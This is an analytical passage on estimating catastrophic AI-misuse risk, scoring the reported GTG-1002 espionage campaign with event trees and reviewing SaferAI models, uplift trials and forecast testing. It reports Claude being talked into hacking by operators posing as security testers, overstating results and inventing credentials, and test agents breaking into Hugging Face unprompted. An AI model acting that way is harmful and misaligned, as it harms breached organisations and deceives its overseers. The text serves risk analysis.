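Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

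Human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the work. The operators approved the main decisions, such as when to move from searching for weaknesses to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Because operators spend so little time, they can make more attempts, which increases the number of precursors a year but not the score of each one.

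In this example, a catastrophe is a single cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion of damage, the same threshold as in the invented register's forecast.

| Step | Did it occur? |
|---|---|
| Persuade the model to help | Yes |
| Find weaknesses and break in | Yes, at a handful of the 30 or so targets |
| Steal passwords and move through the network | Yes |
| Copy valuable data | Yes |
| Pass lasting access to other teams | Probably |
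| Damage or shut down systems | Not reported |
| Cause $10 billion of damage | No |

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists the techniques the group used, such as searching database tables for accounts with special privileges. A standard list helps analysts mark the steps consistently, but the entry cites Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. Anthropic's accounts also differ slightly. The 2025 report mentions technology companies and government agencies among the organisations the group got into, while Guru and colleagues add critical infrastructure. The difference matters for the tree because someone inside a power company's network is closer to causing great damage than someone inside a ministry's email.

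As in the NRC's scoring, the analyst treats barriers that failed as certain to fail and gives the others their usual chance of failing. Claude's safeguards did not prevent the intrusions, so they are scored as certain to fail. Anthropic later banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Even if every victim then removed the intruders, the analyst must include the chance that some would not have done so in time.

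The table gives the chance that each remaining barrier fails over the whole campaign. All of these probabilities are assumptions for this example, and none comes from Anthropic.

| Barrier that would have to fail | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims remove the intruders in time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Whoever has the access prefers spying to causing damage | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The access does not reach systems whose failure could cost billions | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
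| Responders keep the damage below $10 billion | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Score (all four multiplied)** | **1 in 20 million** | **1 in 50,000** | **1 in 400** |

Claude's unreliability was another obstacle. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A more reliable model would remove much of this obstacle, so the same campaign with a later model could deserve a higher score.

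### How much the score depends on the analyst

The high score is 50,000 times the low one, although no single barrier's estimates differ by more than a factor of 50. Under the NRC's thresholds for reactors, the campaign would be a significant precursor at the high score and not a precursor at the low one.

These extremes assume that the analyst is wrong in the same direction about every barrier. A *Monte Carlo simulation* instead draws a value for each barrier at random from its range, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, errors are independent, and the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The 90% range for the score is then 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 5,300, a spread of about 290-fold. The real uncertainty is probably between 290-fold and 50,000-fold, because an analyst who is too pessimistic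 about one barrier is likely to be too pessimistic about others.

The simulation's median score is about 1 in 89,000, but its mean is about 1 in 20,000 because a few high draws pull it up. An analyst adding up the scores of many incidents to get a yearly rate needs the mean.

The 50,000-fold gap is the product of gaps of 5, 50, 10 and 20. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which shows how much each factor contributes. Disagreement about the attackers' preference for spying accounts for 36% of the total, and disagreement about the responders' ability to limit the damage accounts for 28%. Evidence on how often saboteurs obtain access that spies first gained would therefore narrow the gap more than better data on how quickly victims remove intruders.

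### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Better probabilities could come from a model of how attacks unfold. The research organisation SaferAI has developed the most detailed public method for AI misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps. Analysts choose a set of attack scenarios, break each into measurable factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, estimate how each factor changes with those indicators, and combine the results. For each scenario,

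yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the yearly harm is $20 million. If AI raises these figures to 25 groups, 12 attempts, 8% and $2.2 million, the harm rises by 164% to about $53 million, even though no single factor rises by more than 60%.

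*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The baselines came from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and news reports, using data mostly from before attackers used AI widely. These sources often disagreed by a wide margin, and attackers seldom publicise their failures. An expert reviewed each baseline.

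The researchers then linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. For example, an expert might judge how a criminal's chance of getting into a small company's network would change with a model that can exploit a certain vulnerability.

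Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because even one required about 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasoning online and revised their answers.

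For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran the ransomware scenario this way to compare the simulated experts with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The model multiplies these quantities, so if three of them are each half the human figure, the result is one-eighth as large. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

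To combine the experts' answers, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picked one expert and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. A pessimist's estimates were therefore combined only with that same pessimist's other estimates, which avoids the GTG-1002 simulation's assumption that errors are independent.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for phishing by amateurs. Systems that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk further. Murray and colleagues report each result with an interval that covers the middle half of the simulated outcomes. For the human experts, the mean was above this entire interval, a sign of a heavy tail. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

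The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by top-level state groups and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed rare, large values from the average. For example, a baseline with a 95% chance of a $1 million loss and a 5% chance of a $100 million loss has a mean of about $6 million. Replacing it with a narrow range around $1 million cuts the mean by more than 80%, even if there is no reason to think that attacks have become less harmful.

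GTG-1002 is a good reason not to treat the estimated fall for espionage as evidence that AI makes state espionage less dangerous. At about the time of the study, a state-sponsored group was using a current model for espionage, and Anthropic concluded from the case that AI could now do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers. However, one campaign cannot establish the average effect, and Claude's invented findings do fit the prediction that AI would mislead attackers.

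The study's "current" AI is also out of date. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities at close to the level of the most skilled humans. The study's estimates for systems that solve every benchmark task may now be a better guide than its estimates for October 2025 systems.

Even with perfect estimates, these models would supply only some of the probabilities needed to score GTG-1002. Much of their detail covers breaking in and moving through networks, which the group had already done. The espionage scenario ends with stolen data, but two other scenarios follow attackers from an organisation's ordinary computers into the systems that control machinery, and could help estimate the probability for the third barrier in the table. None of the nine models estimates how often spies turn to sabotage. The models also estimate average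 yearly losses, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses would need separate modelling.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with an earlier proposal, also led by Jackson, to use Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks that follow one chain of attack steps. The earlier proposal's networks would represent a wider system, including defences, and would be used to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a set level of risk. Crossing that level could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

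SaferAI's detailed chains are better for finding the steps where AI helps attackers most. For deciding whether a model is too risky to release, a wider network is better because it can include the defences attackers would face. SaferAI's current models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI.

Each yes-or-no cause added to a variable in the network doubles the number of probabilities to estimate. A variable with ten such causes requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and there is little data for any of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

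What a network does well is handle steps that depend on a common cause. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so an analyst who treats three steps as independent gets 0.5³ = 12.5%. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

almost three times as high. With five steps, the correct figure is more than nine times as high. A network avoids this mistake by including skill as a variable that affects every step.

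SaferAI handles this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. In this example, the right answers are 50%, 82% and 89%, because skilled attackers make up a larger share of those who remain after each step. Multiplying these gives 36.5% again. The method is sound if experts make this adjustment, but it is hard to do by intuition. Many other models assume the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

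### A laboratory trial of novices

Experiments can replace judgement for some steps. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, novices attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. Of those with access to mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The trial had 153 participants, so these rates correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the 95% interval for AI's effect ranges from reducing the chance of completion by about 80% to almost tripling it. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't make completion ten times as likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller increase that would still be dangerous.

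The completion rate is also useful for scoring. In a tree for a biological attack, an analyst could give a novice with AI help about a 5% chance of passing this step, with a range of roughly 1% to 13%. This range comes from an experiment, unlike those in the GTG-1002 table. It would not apply to trained scientists or newer models. The analyst would also need separate estimates for obtaining materials and for turning a virus into a weapon.

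Jackson and colleagues expect such trials to become more important because attacks carried out without AI will get harder to find, leaving no natural baseline. But trials can't test some steps. For example, researchers can recruit novices for a laboratory study, but they can't recruit elite state hackers for a real espionage campaign.

### Incidents without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker directed them, so the break-in was a precursor to an accident with AI agents rather than to misuse.

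An analyst should not score it with the GTG-1002 tree. In all three columns, that tree's strongest barrier is the attackers' preference for spying over causing damage. An agent trying to complete a test may have no preference about damage. Deleting the barrier would raise the middle score a hundredfold, to 1 in 500, and would still leave out the barriers that matter in such a case.

A tree for this kind of accident would start with the test. Its barriers might include the test's isolation from the internet, the agents' training to stay within their instructions, the developer's monitoring, the outside company's defences and the ability to shut the agents down. The scores would count towards a separate yearly rate for accidents, because adding them to the misuse rate would overstate the danger from human attackers, who took no part in this event.

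### Objections to scoring

The most serious objection is that nobody has a validated model of AI misuse comparable to the NRC's plant models. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can validate a model of catastrophes without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. This objection rules out quoting the middle score of 1 in 50,000 as a measured fact, but it matters less for uses that do not depend on the absolute number.

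A catastrophe may also come by a path missing from the tree. For example, GTG-1002's automated attack system might leak to a group that wants to cause destruction. If that path had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe (another assumed figure), adding it would raise the middle score sixfold. Since new paths can only add to the total, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models in effect give lower bounds on risk. This is true only if the probabilities already in the tree are not too high.

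Hindsight can also bias the probabilities. An analyst who knows that a campaign ended without a disaster may see its failure as inevitable, and after a catastrophe might see every similar incident as an obvious warning. Analysts would reduce this bias by writing down the tree and the usual strength of each barrier before reading how the incident ended, and by having a second analyst score the incident without seeing the first score. SaferAI's researchers worry about a related problem in their own study, where experts who reviewed finished baselines may have stayed too close to them.

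### Rankings and weak barriers

Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show the same measure reducing it most. Similarly, analysts can disagree about two incidents' scores and still agree about which is higher. Suppose GTG-1002 had run a second campaign, identical to the first except that it reached a power grid's control system. The probability that the third barrier fails would then be 1 instead of 0.05 to 0.5. The second campaign's score would be 2 to 20 times the first's, whatever the analyst believed about the other three barriers, because their probabilities are the same in both campaigns and cancel out.

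Rankings are less reliable when the incidents involve different kinds of attackers. Suppose extortionists had the same access as the GTG-1002 spies, and a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious damage by mistake. The chance that the spies' access leads to deliberate damage is 1 in 1,000 in the low case and 1 in 20 in the high case. The extortionists therefore rank above the spies in the low case and below them in the high case. Such a ranking can depend on the same guess about intent that makes the absolute scores unreliable.

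Guru and colleagues tested how much the ranking of their 832 banned accounts depended on technical skill, one part of their risk score. When they removed it, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.96. The same test would work for scores from an event tree. A stable ranking could still be wrong if every version of the score left out the same important factor.

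Trees can also show which barriers are weak. In all three columns of the GTG-1002 table, the barrier most likely to fail, or tied for most likely, is victims removing the intruders. This agreement means little by itself because all three columns rest on one person's assumptions, but it would be informative if independent analysts reached the same result. Halving any of the four probabilities halves the score, so the weakest barrier is not necessarily the best one to strengthen. But halving a 50% chance that victims leave intruders in place is probably easier than halving a 1% chance that spies turn to sabotage, which defenders can hardly influence.

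## How can such an estimate be tested?

Waiting for a $10 billion event is a poor way to check the register's forecast of 0.01 such events a year. Even if none occurred, it would take 33 years for the evidence to favour that rate over 0.1 a year by 20 to 1, and attackers and AI models would change many times by then.

Analysts can instead test the method on past disasters of other kinds, and test what the estimate implies about smaller, more frequent events.

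### Leaving out the largest events

In a *hold-out test*, the analyst removes part of the record, fits the curve to the rest and checks whether it predicts the missing part. For terrorism, the fairest version would fit the curve only to attacks from before September 11, 2001. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* comes close. Its 48% estimate for international attacks, mentioned earlier, uses attacks from 1968 to 1997, so an analyst could have calculated it in 1998.

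The 48% is the chance that such an attack would occur in a set of attacks as large as that 30-year record. If attacks had continued at the same pace, the chance for 1998–2001 would have been about 8%. An analyst who used the curve would have considered such an attack unlikely but had no reason to dismiss the possibility.

Clauset and Woodard did this calculation a decade after September 11, so it was not a true forecast. The result also depends on the data and method, as the following estimates show. Each leaves out the attack itself.

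| Data and method | Chance of an attack that large | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| International attacks, 1968–1997 | 48% | 31–61% |
| A second database, 1970–2007 | 53% | 12–85% |
| Attacks in developed countries, tail threshold estimated | 3% | 1–5% |
| The same attacks, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 23% | 4–50% |
| Attacks with explosives, one power law | 37% | 17–77% |
| The same attacks, with a separate power law above 80 deaths | About 4% | Not given |

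The last estimate comes from Mohler (2013), *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The original method sets the start of the tail where the largest gap between the fitted and actual shares of attacks above each size is smallest. Both shares are tiny for the deadliest 40 or 50 attacks, so the gap can be small there even when the fit is bad. Mohler's two-part curve fits better, but he chose the 80-death boundary by eye and acknowledges that so few attacks may not be enough to estimate the tail.

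Mohler also suggests asking how large an attack the fitted curve allows. With the original exponent, there is a 5% chance that the worst attack in the record would have killed more than about 12,000 people, and a 1% chance of more than 37,000. Experts can judge whether knives or guns could ever kill that many, and if those weapons could not, one curve should not cover every type of weapon.

Researchers can also test the method on simulated data, where they know the true answer. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tried it in six set-ups, with 1,000 simulated records in each. Its 90% intervals for the chance of a catastrophe should have contained the true value about 90% of the time. They did in four set-ups, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. The results depended on the shape of the simulated data and on whether the method was given the starting point of the tail.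 Analysts don't know either of these for real attacks.

A model that fits past data well can still predict badly if conditions change. In a comment, White (2013) gives the example of assassinations of US presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast based on the record would have been zero assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. In 1902, a forecast based on the recent rate would have been five during the twentieth century, but there was one.

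### Cyber losses before NotPetya

Nobody appears to have published a hold-out test for NotPetya, the malware that spread in June 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. An analyst could run one by fitting a curve to losses known by May 2017 and calculating the chance of a $10 billion event in the following year. The analyst would have to exclude loss figures revised after that date. Henderson and colleagues use a list of 24 cyber events from the past 30 years that each cost at least $800 million. Six are from the last decade, which leaves about 18 for the test, so the standard error of α would be about a quarter of its value.

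NotPetya would also test whether a curve fitted to everyday cyber losses can predict attacks by a different group of attackers. Criminals cause most everyday losses, while the American and British governments blame NotPetya on the Russian military.

Researchers were already forecasting data breaches before 2017. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) fitted a model to 2,253 American breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015. The model gave a 25.7% chance of another breach of at least 80 million records within three years. Within those three years, Equifax disclosed a breach affecting about 147 million people, and Yahoo disclosed the breach of three billion accounts mentioned earlier.

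One event with a forecast chance of 26% does not refute a model. But Edwards and colleagues had already noticed that the largest breaches departed from their lognormal curve, even though the curve passed a test of overall fit. That test covered breaches of every size, most of them small, so passing it was weak evidence that the curve fit the largest ones.

### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

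The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The accident at Three Mile Island came four years later, when American plants had accumulated only 400 to 500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of an accident that early was about 2%. The table compares the same rate with later experience, using rounded totals.

| Reactors | Reactor-years | Accidents expected at 1 in 20,000 | What happened |
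|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 1979 | 450 | 0.02 | 1 accident |
| United States, since then | 4,500 | 0.2 | None |
| Worldwide, all years | 20,000 | 1 | 3 major accidents, with 5 damaged cores |

Critics took Three Mile Island as evidence that the study was far too optimistic. Its defenders replied that one accident cannot establish a rate, and that the study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk. In 1978, before the accident, the Lewis Committee had been unable to tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the stated uncertainty was much too small.

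The worldwide comparison depends on what counts as one accident. Three of the five damaged cores were at Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami disabled the cooling, so the five cores can be counted as three accidents. If the expected number is one, the chance of at least three accidents is 8%, but the chance of at least five independent ones is 0.4%. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose reactor was very different from the American designs the study covered, reduces the count to two. Including smaller fuel melts at early reactors would raise it.

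In the first report of the US precursor programme, published in 1982, Minarick and Kukielka used precursors to estimate a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–1979. That is 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure and close to the rate implied by the one accident that occurred. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, argued for a much lower estimate.

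If the 1982 rate had continued, the United States would have had about 8 to 20 more accidents by now, but it has had none. Either the scores were too high or the plants became much safer after 1979. The sharp fall in significant precursors since then supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

The current scores are also hard to test. The scores for the 57 significant precursors listed by the NRC, which exclude Three Mile Island itself, add up to roughly one expected accident, and one happened. But one accident is consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so the scores could be up to about 40 times too high or five times too low.

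### Forecasts about smaller events

An estimate of catastrophic risk also makes predictions that can be tested within a year. The register predicts 10 incidents of at least $10 million next year. If that forecast is right and incidents are independent, the count will be between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time. A count of 30 would be strong evidence against the forecast, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

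Such a check exposed a mistake in a simple model of terrorism. Clauset and Woodard found that a power law fitted to all deadly attacks predicted that 4.0% of them would kill at least ten people, but 7.5% did. Fitting only the attacks with at least ten deaths raised the estimated chance of one as large as September 11 from 18% to 32%.

The same test can be applied to cyber losses. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million and 1.4% exceed $100 million, which is 3.6 times fewer. If the share kept falling by that factor with each tenfold increase in loss, 0.39% would exceed $1 billion, but the actual share is 0.17%. Extending the estimate to $10 billion gives 0.11% at the original rate of decline and 0.02% at the steeper rate seen between $100 million and $1 billion, so a roughly twofold error at $1 billion becomes a fivefold disagreement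 at $10 billion.

Analysts can get more tests from the same record by moving the cut-off date. Cyentia's *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* describes how the research firm does this for cyber incidents. The firm fits its model to data up to a past year, such as 2021, and compares the forecast with what followed.

### Calibration and scoring

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by always giving the average rate. In an invented example, two analysts estimate the chance that each of 100 intruders will reach the victim's backup files. The first analyst gives every intruder 10%. The second gives 2% to the 50 intruders in well-defended networks and 18% to the other 50. One intruder in the well-defended networks succeeds, as do nine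 of the others. Both analysts are calibrated, but only the second showed which intruders were more likely to succeed.

Both analysts are perfectly calibrated, but the second has separated the dangerous intrusions from the rest. A *scoring rule* rewards this. The *Brier score* is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first analyst scores 0.090 and the second 0.084. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) uses this approach to compare common ways of classifying cyber events, looking for the most precise forecasts that are still calibrated.

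Scoring rules are much less useful for catastrophes. In a year without one, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are practically the same. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower scores are better. It separates the two forecasts clearly only if a catastrophe occurs, in which case the forecast of 0.01 scores 4.6 and the forecast of 0.001 scores 6.9. The forecast of 0.001 would need about 250 years without a catastrophe to make up that difference of 2.3.

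### When sources disagree about the damage

Testing a forecast also requires agreement about what happened. At a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, participants wanted to use past incidents to test AI risk models, but noted that sources often differ widely in their estimates of the damage.

Suppose one source always reports losses twice as large as another's. On a curve with α = 1, doubling every loss doubles the number of incidents that reach $10 million, so a year with 10 such incidents in one source would have 20 in the other. If a forecast of 10 were correct, 20 or more would occur only 0.3% of the time, so the higher count would seem to refute it. To avoid this, the analyst should choose the source, and the date for reading its figures, before the year begins.

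Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead of using loss figures, then checked the result against events of known size. The four events of 2020–2024 that cost at least $1 billion all ranked among the ten with the most victims. Three of them ranked in the top three and the other ranked seventh, so the number of victims is a useful but imprecise substitute for losses.

The workshop also suggested testing parts of a model separately. For example, an analyst could compare the model's estimate for one step with the results of an uplift trial before adding those results to the model. Another suggestion was to vary uncertain inputs and see whether the model's conclusions change. This shows which assumptions matter most, though a model whose conclusions hold steady may still be wrong.

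### How far success at lower levels extends

If the register's forecasts for $10 million and $100 million incidents were accurate for ten years, that would be good evidence for the curve up to about $100 million and some evidence for a short extension beyond it. It would not show whether there is a separate group that causes only catastrophes, like the one in the earlier example, because such a group would barely change the number of smaller incidents.

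Failure is more informative. If the curve is already wrong at $100 million, the analyst has little reason to trust it at $10 billion.

### What an estimate should disclose

Cui and colleagues could test the terrorism method because Clauset and Woodard had published their code. An estimate of catastrophic AI misuse should come with at least the following:

- the threshold, unit of harm and period of the forecast, the rule for what counts as one event, and any price assigned to a death;
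- the number of incidents at each level of harm, with their source, the cut-off date and the estimated share missing;
- the shape of the tail, where it starts, the uncertainty in α, and the results of every alternative the analyst tried;
- each probability that rests on judgement, who supplied it and why;
- dated predictions for smaller events, with the source that will settle each one;
- the developments that would require a new estimate, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack.

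Some of these details, especially the chances of success at individual steps, could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend making the general findings public and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. The dated predictions can be public, since a forecast of ten $10 million incidents next year would not help someone plan one.
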